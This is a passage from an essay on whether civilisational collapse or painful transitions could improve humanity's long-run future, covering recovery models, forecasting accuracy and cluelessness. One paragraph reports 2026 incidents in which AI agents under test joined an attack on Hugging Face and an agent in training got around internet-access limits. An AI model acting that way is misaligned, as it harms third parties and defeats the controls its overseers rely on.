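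Tomasik is more optimistic about technology. Civilisations arose independently in several parts of the world, and the Maya matched many achievements of Africa and Asia without contact with them. The case for industry arising independently is weaker because trade already linked distant regions when it began, although he notes that China was also close to industrialising in the early 1800s. He expects written records would let survivors relearn how industry works, but is less sure they would have the resources or social organisation to build it.

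He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who estimates that humanity could return to its present population and productivity within 20,000 years if survivors could share innovations and grow as fast as early farming societies did. Such a delay would hardly matter in a future lasting millions of years, but humanity would have to survive it. At Ord's upper limit for natural extinction risk, about 0.001% a year, humanity would have an 18% chance of dying out in that time. At ten times that risk, the chance would be 86%.

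Rebuilding may also be harder the second time because earlier generations have used up the coal, oil and ores that were easiest to reach. Hanson replies that past growth rates don't seem to have depended much on natural resources. Tomasik leans towards thinking that people would find substitutes, but objects that growth must become impossible below some minimum level of resources. Ruined cities would contain a lot of refined metal, but it corrodes and scatters, so a society that rebuilt within a century would find far more than one that rebuilt after a thousand years. A longer gap would at least give forests and soils time to recover.

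The population might not recover after a catastrophe. Women in most rich countries now have too few children to keep the population steady. If women everywhere averaged 1.5 children, and 2.1 were enough to keep numbers steady, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. A world of 8 billion people would then take about 11 generations to shrink to 200 million, while a world of 1 billion would take about five. The survivors of a catastrophe would therefore have less time to reverse the decline, and fewer researchers and specialised workers to help.

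Hardship might bring back the large families of preindustrial societies, though survivors who remember contraception and small families may not want even four children. Preindustrial birth rates also came with high child mortality and few choices for women, so a world that repopulated that way might be a worse place to live.

### What kind of society would survive?

Survivors could regain today's technology and still build a worse civilisation. Beckstead counts democracy, the abolition of slavery, religious toleration and women's equality among the gains of recent centuries. He suspects historians agree even less about whether these gains were inevitable than about whether technological progress was. A catastrophe might weaken open societies compared with authoritarian ones, and if one culture then came to dominate the world, its values could become permanent. He also fears a return to frequent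 wars. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme, and a more violent world with better technology could build much more dangerous weapons.

Tomasik is most concerned about cooperation. He thinks one of the most important influences on the long-run future is whether countries build advanced AI carefully and in a way that reflects many people's values, or race to build it first. Disasters make war more likely, and war gives governments a reason to develop dangerous technology quickly. He uses nuclear weapons as an example. The American programme began during the Second World War, and later conflicts led the Soviet Union, India, Pakistan and Israel to start their own.

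He considers present society remarkably humane compared with most of history, which suggests that a society rebuilt after a catastrophe would probably be less humane. This argument is persuasive only if present society became humane mostly by luck. If advanced technology requires peaceful and fairly open societies, survivors who regained the technology would probably have regained the openness too.

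Tomasik cites a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that partly supports this more hopeful view. They argue that political institutions that include many people can sustain innovation, while institutions that let a small group exploit everyone else can produce growth only in economies well behind the technological leaders. But a society rebuilding from old books and machines would be well behind the technology it was copying, so it could grow for generations under an oppressive government before it needed to innovate.

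The researcher Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that people who rebuilt civilisation and then settled space would have to be good at cooperating, and so might be more moral than people today. Tomasik answers that they might keep the peace through authoritarian rule or strong loyalty to their own group, neither of which would make them kinder to outsiders.

Tomasik also looks for "silver linings". People who have suffered may care more about the suffering of others, as he has noticed among people he knows, but he also expects that frightened and desperate people would have less energy to care about others. Slower technological development might give people more time to think about its dangers, but a poorer world would have fewer people free to do so. If oil and minerals help to keep authoritarian governments in power, as some political scientists believe, a world with less of them might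 be more democratic. He stresses that other researchers dispute this effect of resources, and some think authoritarian governments cause the heavy dependence on them.

The hope that a common danger would unite people has some experimental support. In the Robbers Cave study of 1954, two hostile groups at a summer camp began to cooperate when they faced problems that neither could solve alone. But a catastrophe that destroyed most of the world's food would also give countries a reason to fight over what was left.

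Beckstead considers two further arguments that a setback could help. The first is that modern civilisation does more harm than good because of its effects on the environment, animals and traditional cultures. He thinks its benefits are clearly greater, and that people could correct many of its faults with far less harm than a catastrophe would cause. The second is that a catastrophe might set back industry more than science and social progress, so that humanity would be wiser when it reached the most dangerous technologies. He doubts that people can prepare well for a technology decades before it arrives. He expects the quality of the people and institutions in charge at the time to matter more, and a catastrophe could easily make both worse.

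Judgements about these futures also depend on how much weight someone gives to suffering. Tomasik wrote partly for pure negative utilitarians, who think that only reducing suffering matters. In 2013 he thought that even they might want to prevent catastrophes, because a disaster that humanity survived could lead to war, a reckless AI race and more suffering in the long run. In a July 2015 note, he was less hopeful about this argument because some dangers, such as malicious biotechnology, now seemed to him to have a significant chance of causing extinction relative to their chance of causing only disorder. Since extinction would prevent humanity from spreading suffering into space, he stopped supporting efforts to reduce existential risks other than those from AI.

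Tomasik changed his estimate of how likely a catastrophe would be to leave survivors, and given his values, that was enough to reverse his conclusion. His view on whether survivors would be better off did not change. He had also written that nobody should ever support a catastrophe, even if it seemed likely to improve the far future, because so many other people care about preventing the harm.

### Catastrophes that end something worse

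A disaster might also improve the future by breaking up a terrible regime. Greaves gives the example of a worldwide dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. Overthrowing it would enormously improve humanity's prospects. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) calls such an event an existential eucatastrophe, which it defines as an event that leaves much more expected value than there was before. The origin of life may have been one. Greaves specifies that the gain must be at least comparable to the expected value of humanity's entire future before the event.

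Suppose a free future is worth 100 and a future under the dictatorship is worth 5. If there is a 1% chance of escape after the takeover, the expected value is then about 6. An escape raises it to 100, so it counts as a eucatastrophe, but it only restores what the takeover destroyed. Greaves describes the sequence as a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe.

Suppose a natural disaster destroys the dictatorship, leaving humanity with a 20% chance of rebuilding a free world and an 80% chance of dying out. The disaster raises the expected value from about 6 to 20. If it struck a free world instead, it would lower the expected value from 100 to 20. A disaster can therefore look beneficial when the alternative is a terrible regime that hardly anyone can escape, but few real governments come close to that. A dictatorship with soldiers, bunkers and food stores might also survive a disaster better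 than its opponents would.

### Repeated collapses

A civilisation that recovered from a collapse would eventually regain the technology that made the collapse possible, and might collapse again. One can account for this by modelling history as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability of moving from each one to each of the others. In one version, humanity moves from preindustrial life to early industry, and then to a dangerous stage in which people can make weapons that could destroy civilisation. If it gets through that stage, it settles other planets and eventually other star systems, after which no single disaster is likely to destroy everyone. Humanity can die out at any of the earlier stages or fall back to a previous one.

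An invented case with fewer states shows how the calculation works. Each time civilisation passes through the dangerous stage, it has a 50% chance of lasting success, a 10% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of collapse. Humanity recovers from 80% of collapses and then enters the dangerous stage again with the same odds. If P is the overall chance of lasting success from the start of that stage, then

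P = 0.5 + (0.4 × 0.8 × P),

so P = 0.5/0.68, or about 74%. Immediately after a collapse, humanity must first recover, so its chance is 80% of 74%, or about 59%.

In this example, extinction lowers the chance of eventual success by 74 percentage points, and a collapse lowers it by about 15. But a collapse is four times as likely, so multiplying each loss by its probability gives 7.4 points for extinction and 5.9 for collapse. This supports Beckstead's guess that the two kinds of disaster threaten the long-run future to a roughly similar degree.

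Assume that civilisation has a 74% chance of lasting success without a collapse and an 80% chance of recovering from one. A collapse would then improve humanity's prospects only if the recovered civilisation had more than a 92% chance of lasting success, because 80% of 92% is about 74%. Better institutions or painful memories might make the recovered civilisation safer, but they would have to cut the risk of eventual failure by more than two-thirds, from 26% to under 8%.

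Even 92% is too low if civilisation would learn the same lessons from any later collapse, because the present civilisation could then benefit from them without collapsing now. If Q is the chance of success for a civilisation that has learned from a collapse, the present civilisation's chance is 0.5 + 0.32Q if it does not collapse now and 0.8Q if it does. Collapsing now is an improvement only if Q is above 104%, which is impossible.

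A fresh start looks better to someone who is pessimistic about the present. Suppose the chance of direct success is only 20% and the chance of collapse is 70%, with extinction still at 10%. The overall chance of success is then about 45%. A recovered civilisation would need a 57% chance of success for this collapse to help, or 83% if later collapses would teach the same lessons. Those figures are at least possible, but each collapse would still have to make the next attempt much safer than the one before.

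The simple model may also overstate the prospects for recovery because it gives every civilisation the same chances. A civilisation with fewer resources than the one before may have a lower chance of direct success. Suppose that chance falls by a fifth after every collapse, from 50% to 40% to 32%, while the chance of extinction stays at 10% and the chance of collapse rises by the difference. The overall chance of success is then about 70% at the start and 49% just after the first collapse. In that case, saving resources for later civilisations could be worth more than helping the first survivors rebuild quickly.

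Scarcity could also make the dangerous stage last longer. If a civilisation has a 0.5% chance of disaster each year and needs 140 years to reach safety, it has about a 50% chance of surviving that long. If a poorer successor needs 280 years, its chance is about 25%. Even a setback too small to count as a collapse would matter. A ten-year delay would reduce the original chance from about 50% to 47%, unless people used the extra time for protective work.

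### Can a small disaster prevent a large one?

A disaster that leaves civilisation standing might still frighten people into preventing something worse. Tomasik compares this to inoculation and gives the founding of the United Nations after the Second World War as a possible example. Even a small reduction in risk could outweigh the deaths. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people. A smaller disaster that killed a million would, on average, prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced that chance by more than 0.1 percentage points. The average reduction would be 0.1 points if just one in 50 such disasters led to measures that halved the risk.

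But if one warning in 50 instead caused enough hostility to raise the chance of the larger disaster from 10% to 15%, the added risk would cancel the benefit. Tomasik thinks early harm usually leads to more harm. He argues that the Second World War would not have happened without the First, and that revenge keeps many conflicts going. The United Nations may have made later wars less likely, but it took two world wars to create it.

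People may also learn too narrow a lesson. Beckstead observes that campaigners for better pandemic protection often mention the 1918 influenza, but that it seems to have done much less to make people worry about nuclear weapons. He also doubts that the benefit of a warning would outweigh the harm if the first disaster was large enough to endanger progress or political freedom.

Some campaigners for AI regulation reject the idea of waiting for a warning, arguing that people may not understand what a disaster means. If an AI system managing an electricity grid caused blackouts that killed several thousand people, one company might blame a storm and another a faulty update. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on a different explanation or stopped paying attention, and the next failure might seem normal. A disaster is more likely to change policy if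 people already understand the danger and someone has a workable proposal ready. But campaigners can explain the danger and write proposals without a disaster, and that work might have changed policy anyway.

The AI incidents of 2026 had mixed results. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI evaluation group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The pause did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's limits on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after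 agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), and OpenAI announced a broader pause.

The political response was weaker. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord, which companies are free to ignore (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, September 2026). The US Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies, but that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure did not prompt it (Axios, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, September 2026).

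## How far ahead can the outcome be forecast?

Every model so far has required someone to supply a probability, such as the chance that a reform succeeds or that survivors recover. Over 200 years, for instance, path B needed a success chance above 72%. Research on forecasting shows how people can estimate such probabilities and how far ahead their forecasts have been accurate.

### From a story to a probability

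A scenario is a story about how events might unfold. To turn it into a forecast, one splits it into steps, estimates the chance of each step assuming that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these chances. Path B might reach its better later state in five steps: the government survives the hard years, it keeps the reforms going for all 20 of those years, the reforms raise output, most people share in the gain, and no later government undoes it. If each step has an 80% chance, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the plan is about twice as likely to fail as to succeed. To reach 72% overall, each step would need a chance of about 94%.

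Each step's probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the government is competent, and that a competent government completes all five steps while an incompetent one completes none. Each step considered alone then has an 80% chance, and so does the whole sequence, because a government that completes the first step will complete the rest. Multiplying the five separate figures would give 33%, which is far too low.

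Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also gives the chance of reaching the outcome by only one route. If a society whose first plan fails still has a 20% chance of reaching the same later state some other way, the total chance rises from 33% to 46%. Anyone can make an outcome look improbable by listing enough steps, so it helps to check whether each one is necessary.

Most people tend to find a story more convincing when an added detail supplies a cause, even though the detail can't make the story more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break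 off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although the two events together can't be more likely than the break in relations alone.

A worse-then-better story such as "hardship will discredit the old elite, new leaders will build better institutions, and the country will be richer in 50 years" sounds more likely than "the country will be richer in 50 years". But the shorter claim is at least as likely, because it also covers every other way the country might get richer.

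### Predicting an outcome and causing it

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome if an event happens, which can differ from the chance if someone makes the event happen. Suppose countries with capable governments prosper 70% of the time and other countries 20% of the time, whether or not they adopt a certain reform. Suppose also that four-fifths of the countries that reform have capable governments, compared with one-fifth of the countries that don't reform. Then 60% of the reforming countries prosper, compared with 30% of the rest. A forecaster who gives a reforming country a 60% chance is right on average, but a country with a weak government still has a 20% chance if it copies the reform.

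Comparing trajectories requires a causal forecast, because it asks how the same society would fare on path A and on path B. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference between the two kinds of forecast in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, in response to the political scientist Paul Poast. They say a policymaker would learn something from a forecast of a 30% chance that Iran will openly acquire nuclear weapons, but far more from a forecast of how that chance would change if the United States eased its sanctions or threatened to attack.

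Asking forecasters for both conditional probabilities doesn't fully solve the problem. The United States might threaten an attack because it had discovered that Iran was close to building a bomb. A forecaster who allowed for this would give a high probability that Iran builds a bomb if threatened, but that probability would not measure the effect of the threat. It is also impossible to check both forecasts, because a society can take only one of the two paths.

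### What forecasters have achieved

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the longest-range test with clear scores. It uses forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, almost all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. The outcomes were known by 2022.

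One way to score such forecasts is to pick random pairs of events, one that happened and one that didn't, and measure how often the forecasters gave the higher probability to the one that happened. Guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly scores 1.

| Subject and forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
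| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Some people can therefore predict some political events 25 years ahead. The specialists put the chance of proliferation at just over 70% for Pakistan and North Korea, which both later tested nuclear weapons, while the other forecasters put it at just over 50%. The specialists were also more often right when they predicted proliferation. When they put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. But specialists did no better than other forecasters on questions about borders.

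The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps when an outcome has regular causes that outsiders don't easily see. A country needs particular technology and motives to build a nuclear bomb, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons. He adds that some things are easier to predict in the long run than in the short run, such as the effect of economic development on democracy. Similarly, a reform's eventual result could be easier to predict than when it will arrive. Such a forecast would help most when the length of the wait matters little, but on path B every extra year of the dip does more harm.

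Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they had few forecasters, most of whom finished the nuclear questions in about an hour. They also chose things that change slowly, in a fairly calm period of history, which they call "loading the methodological dice". A harmful transition, by contrast, is a fast change in an unsettled period.

Forecasters who expect calm also score better in calm periods. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. No such war occurred, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. Their record on proliferation therefore gives little reason to trust them about rare catastrophes.

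Forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk builds up over time. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63%. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years raised their 10- and 25-year estimates by less than a constant risk would require. The same error would make the baseline look safer than it is, because much of its danger comes from risks that last a long time.

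### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a larger test in 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people spent four months forecasting threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Some were experts on the subject, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They worked in four stages and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

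Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a forecasting tournament whose organisers hoped that discussion would bring the views of experts and superforecasters closer together. In most categories of risk, it didn't. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Choosing one group's forecasts over the other's can change which of two trajectories looks better, as it did in Clancy's study of the returns to science.

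By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute checked them to see whether the experts or the superforecasters deserved more trust. The two groups were about equally accurate overall but made different mistakes. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual results an average chance of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

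The institute also compared people's forecasts with two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the present trend would continue. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median still didn't beat the rule that the trend would continue.

Simple rules do well when trends persist and rare events don't happen, as was mostly the case on these questions, so this result is less discouraging than it sounds. But harmful transitions break trends, on purpose or by accident. Extending the present trend may give a usable forecast of path A for some years, but it gives no forecast of path B. Anyone proposing the transition therefore has to rely on the kind of judgment that did no better than the simple rules.

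The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the early questions and how likely they thought the various catastrophes were by 2100, so accuracy did not help settle the larger disagreement either. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030, when the institute can test whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over eight.

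### Horizons that nobody has tested

Few past predictions can be used to measure how accurate long-range forecasts are. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts were too vague to count as right or wrong. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if nobody keeps collecting the statistics it refers to.

Some forecasts cover longer periods. Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* describes a tournament in which 20 professional forecasters and members of the public predicted measures of technology, development and social progress over the next century. Tetlock's 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war within 50 and 100 years, and researchers can score those forecasts in 2047 and 2097. The specialists and the others gave nearly the same estimates, about 30% for 50 years and 40% for 100, so relying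 on the specialists would hardly change the estimate even if their better record carried over to these questions.

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad says he knows of no study of how accurate forecasts are over centuries, outside a few narrow scientific fields, and that most economists and risk analysts decline to make forecasts that far ahead. He also points out that predicting value is harder than predicting any one quantity. It may be fairly easy to estimate how many deaths a supply of mosquito nets will prevent, but the nets also affect population, economic growth and what governments provide, and the value of the outcome depends on all of these.

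The longest test of political forecasting covers 25 years. In the invented example, a test of that length would end five years after the dip and 75 years before path B breaks even.

### Will the difference last?

Even if people correctly forecast the later state, they may not know how long the improvement would make a difference. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models events after which it no longer matters which of two options people chose. Some destroy a gain, as when a new government abolishes a good constitution. Others bring about the same gain under the other option, as when a country that never had the revolution adopts the same constitution peacefully.

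If such events occur at a constant rate r, the chance that the difference survives for t years is e^(−rt). At 1% a year, less than 1% of the original difference remains on average after 500 years. At 0.01% a year, about 95% remains. The same formula applies to a constant risk of extinction, but here people may still be alive and prosperous, though no better off for what their ancestors endured.

Cancelling events therefore raise the chance of success that path B needs by about as much as an equal yearly risk of extinction does. If these events begin after the dip, B needs a chance of success above 90% when their rate is 1% a year, and above 54% when it is 0.1%.

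Tarsney applies the idea to a choice between two ways of spending $1 million. One is to fund public health programmes, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is to reduce the risk that humanity dies out in the next thousand years. He assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for that whole period, they could cut this risk by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys its share of that effort. On these assumptions, the money lowers the risk by 2 in 100 trillion, which he regards as a very cautious figure.

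The table gives the expected value of spending the money on survival, counting the health programmes as 1.

| Yearly rate of cancelling events | If humanity settles other stars | If it stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.1% | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 0.01% | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 0.001% | 33,200 | 0.0012 |

With space settlement, spending on survival is better if cancelling events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years, a rate of about 0.0135% a year. Without settlement, they would have to happen less often than about once every 80 million years. The gap is this large because settlers spread out in every direction, so a difference that lasts ten times as long also reaches about a thousand times as many stars. Its value can therefore grow ten-thousandfold.

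The thresholds depend heavily on the other assumptions. If $1 million lowered the risk by one in ten billion, and life on Earth became a hundred times as valuable as it is today, survival would be the better thing to spend it on at any rate below about 0.6% a year, even without space settlement. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the model is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for giving an answer.

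The rate of cancelling events is also unknown, and that uncertainty favours long-lasting effects for the same reason that uncertain discount rates do in Weitzman's argument. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a year, an average of 48% of the difference remains after 500 years, nearly all of it from the low-rate case. When Tarsney allows for this uncertainty, spending on survival comes out at least 47 times better than the health programmes, even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the stars and, if that happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a very low rate. The result then depends on the one-in-a-million chance that both occur.

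Most harmful transitions aim to change institutions or values. Tarsney suspects that such changes have less lasting effects than ensuring survival does, because later generations can undo them or achieve them anyway. Someone using his model to defend a revolution should therefore assume a higher rate of such events than someone using it to defend protection against asteroids.

Historical research partly supports that caution. Thorstad reports that half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, economists found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most heavily bombed areas and the rest. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. A few effects seem to have lasted for centuries, such as lower trust in the African regions that lost the most people to the slave trade. But some of these findings are disputed,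 and most concern events whose immediate effects were also enormous.

Evidence that differences between futures fade over time makes both lasting damage and lasting improvement less likely than people might expect. This weakens the case for a harmful transition, because the harm has already happened by the time the difference fades.

### When nobody can tell which way the effects go

A difference might also last forever without anyone being able to tell whether it is good or bad. Thorstad's example is the Roman sack of Carthage, which helped shape the modern world, though we still can't easily tell whether the sack made the world better.

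The philosopher James Lenman argues in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that people can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences of nearly any choice, because even trivial acts change who lives in every later century. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on an impulse, which leads, many generations later, to the birth of Adolf Hitler. Lenman concludes that a moral theory that judges acts only by their total consequences gives people almost no guidance.

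One response is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Greaves accepts this in *Cluelessness* (2016) for what she calls simple cases. For example, helping a stranger across the road might lead to a dictatorship a century later, but so might not helping. The evidence favours neither possibility, so one can treat them as equally likely and decide by the foreseeable benefit to the stranger.

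She thinks complex cases are harder because there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Saving children's lives in a poor country, for example, may affect population growth, politics and the economy in ways researchers have studied, some good and some bad. Harmful transitions are nearly always complex cases. A revolution may spread political rights, but it may also lead later movements to believe that violence works. Each possibility has its own causes and evidence, so the two do not cancel out.

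When two options are equally good, adding a minor benefit to one makes it better, but in a complex case, learning that a revolution would also save a few lives wouldn't settle whether it was better overall. Greaves suggests representing this uncertainty with a range of probabilities rather than one number, an approach that needs its own decision rules.

Tarsney considers whether the expected value of a civilisation's survival might be close to zero because good and bad futures balance, and replies that such an exact balance would be an improbable coincidence. That is a good answer to the claim that the long-run effects cancel out, but it doesn't answer people who are clueless in Greaves's sense. They think that the total may be large and that the evidence doesn't show whether it is positive or negative.

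### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

Probabilities also leave out whatever people fail to imagine. Someone weighing the long-run effects of the steam engine in 1780 could not have included nuclear weapons or a warming climate. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that this unawareness makes complex cluelessness much worse. A list of possible futures needs a category such as "something else", and nobody has good grounds for giving that category a precise probability or value. He thinks that if it could contain enormous gains or losses, the evidence usually can't show that one option has better total consequences than another.

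One reply is that past surprises are some guide to future ones. If most unexpected effects of earlier reforms were mildly good, for instance, one could expect the same of the next reform. But this works only if the next reform resembles the earlier ones, and the transitions with the largest stakes tend to have no precedent. Another reply, which Thorstad attributes to Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, is to pay for research that looks for the missing possibilities. Thorstad agrees that this helps when a few hours of reading would reveal those possibilities, but expects less from it when they are harder to find.

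People can be unaware of options as well as outcomes. Thorstad describes someone who runs from attackers into a dead end and considers turning left, turning right or fighting, without noticing a steam pipe that could drive the attackers off. A government that thinks it must choose between two paths may have overlooked a third that reaches the same later state with less harm along the way. Russia's reformers in the 1990s, for example, could have kept the minimum wage from collapsing, as Poland's reformers did. Claims that a harm is necessary deserve more suspicion than claims that it would be useful, because calling a harm necessary assumes that nobody has missed an alternative.

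If people are clueless about the total consequences of their options, they seem never to have a reason to prefer one option to another. Few people can believe this about helping a stranger. DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and their co-authors have proposed an answer they call bracketing, in which, roughly, a person sets aside the effects they are clueless about and decides by the rest. If a transition's near-term harm is clear and people are completely clueless about its long-run effects, bracketing counts against the transition.

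However, the result can depend on how one divides the effects. Suppose a transition costs the north of a country 5 units now and later brings it between 6 and 20, while the later effect on the south could be anywhere from a loss of 30 to a gain of 10. Someone who divides the effects by date knows that the present effect is bad but has no idea whether the later total is good or bad, and so rejects the transition. Someone who divides them by region knows that the north will gain overall but has no idea about the south, and so accepts it.

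If we divide the effects person by person, we don't have to choose borders or dates. But an upheaval changes who is born, so nobody can say whether any particular person in the distant future will gain or lose from it. Bracketing would then set aside almost everyone who lives later, even if there were good evidence that people in general would be better off. Someone who defends painful measures against climate change could reasonably object that this rule leaves out most of the people those measures are meant to protect.

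### Is the early harm better known than the later gain?

The early harm usually falls within the time span over which forecasts have a track record, and there is rarely doubt that conditions will get worse at first. The size of the harm is harder to forecast, as the unexpected slumps and deaths after the fall of communism showed. Someone deciding about a transition may therefore know that people will suffer soon without knowing how many or how badly.

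Uncertainty alone does not make the later gain count for less in an expected value. But an unreliable forecast of a large gain is a reason to expect a smaller one, because very large forecasts are often large partly by mistake. Thorstad shows how this works with a model by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. If a person's best guess before seeing the forecast is that the later effect is zero, they should multiply the forecast by

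D = 1/(1 + σ_ε²/σ_U²),

where σ_U is the typical size of true effects and σ_ε is the typical size of forecasting errors.

Suppose someone forecasts that path B will bring 9,800 units of later gain over 1,000 years, against a loss of 800 in the dip. If the forecast errors are typically three times as large as the true effects, D is one-tenth and the expected gain is 980, which is still enough to justify B. If the errors are typically four times as large as the true effects, D is one-seventeenth and the expected gain is about 576, which no longer makes up for the loss.

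The starting guess of zero is open to dispute. Someone who thinks most upheavals do lasting damage should start below zero and would need a more reliable forecast to change their mind, while someone with good evidence that similar reforms have worked could start above it. The model also assumes that forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low, but people who propose a transition may have reasons to exaggerate its benefits.

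A government that can't forecast the whole trajectory may still be able to forecast the first few years and check whether they go as planned. Suppose path B has a 50% chance of success, and the society can return to path A after five years without further loss. By then, an encouraging sign, such as rising investment, appears in 80% of successes and 30% of failures. If it appears, the chance of success rises to 73%, which is high enough to justify continuing through the dip when outcomes are counted over 200 years. But even with the option to turn back, starting B loses 80 units on average, because the sign appears in too many failures. If it appeared in only 10% of failures, starting B would gain 160 units on average.

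## What does a single expected value hide?

Most of the thresholds so far, such as the 54% chance of success that path B needs over 1,000 years, are points where two expected values are equal. An expected value combines all the possible outcomes of a transition into one figure. That figure alone doesn't show how widely the outcomes vary, or how much of the expected value comes from one unlikely outcome.

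### Different gambles with the same average

Over 1,000 years, path A is worth 100,000 units. Two very different gambles have the same expected value.

| Option | Possible totals | Expected value | Chance of doing worse than path A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Path B with a 54.1% chance of success | 109,000 or 89,400 | 100,000 | 45.9% |
| A 1% chance of 10,000 units a year, otherwise immediate extinction | 10 million or 0 | 100,000 | 99% |

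A ruler who cared only about expected value would be indifferent between the three, although the last almost certainly ends in extinction.

A whole civilisation gets only one attempt at a transition, so it can't rely on the common defence of expected value that gains and losses even out over many gambles. Suppose path B has a 60% chance of success, which gives it an expected gain of 1,160 units over 1,000 years. If 1,000 towns tried it independently, the average gain per town would have a 95% chance of falling between about 550 and 1,770 units. A civilisation that tried it once would have a 40% chance of losing 10,600 units, with no other attempts to make up for the loss.

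Another defence of expected value doesn't depend on repeating the gamble. Suppose an epidemic might give each of 1,000 villagers a separate 1% chance of dying, or might instead carry a 1% chance of killing them all together. Each villager faces the same risk in both cases, so a ruler who prefers the separate risks isn't making any villager safer. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi built a theorem on a similar idea, and it remains one of the main arguments for judging gambles by their expected value. The argument is weaker when the danger is extinction, because the villagers' descendants would never exist if everyone died, so their prospects differ between the two cases.

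### When a remote branch decides the result

At even odds over 1,000 years, path B is worth 800 units less than path A. If one chance in a thousand moves from ordinary success to an extraordinary future worth 10,000 units a year from year 21, B's expected value rises by about 9,700 units. B is then worth about 8,900 more than A, even though 999 times out of 1,000 the society gets exactly what it would have got before.

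| Ordinary success | Failure | Extraordinary future | Future of misery | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | −800 |
| 49.9% | 50% | 0.1% | 0 | +8,892 |
| 5% | 94.9% | 0.1% | 0 | +92 |
| 49.8% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% | −1,016 |

In the third row, path B fails about 19 times in 20 and still has the higher expected value. Better evidence about ordinary success would therefore hardly affect the choice. Even a smaller chance of the extraordinary future, about one in 12,000, would make up the missing 800 units. The last row adds an equally unlikely future worth −10,000 units a year, and B falls behind again, so the ranking depends on which unlikely futures the analyst happened to include.

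Leaving out every unlikely outcome would be a mistake too. Engineers design large dams to withstand floods rarer than one in a thousand years. It is better to ask what evidence supports the remote branch and whether the baseline could lead there as well. The branch helps B only if the transition makes the extraordinary future more likely. If path A also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching it, B's expected value is about 810 units lower than A's.

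### Fanaticism and the price of avoiding it

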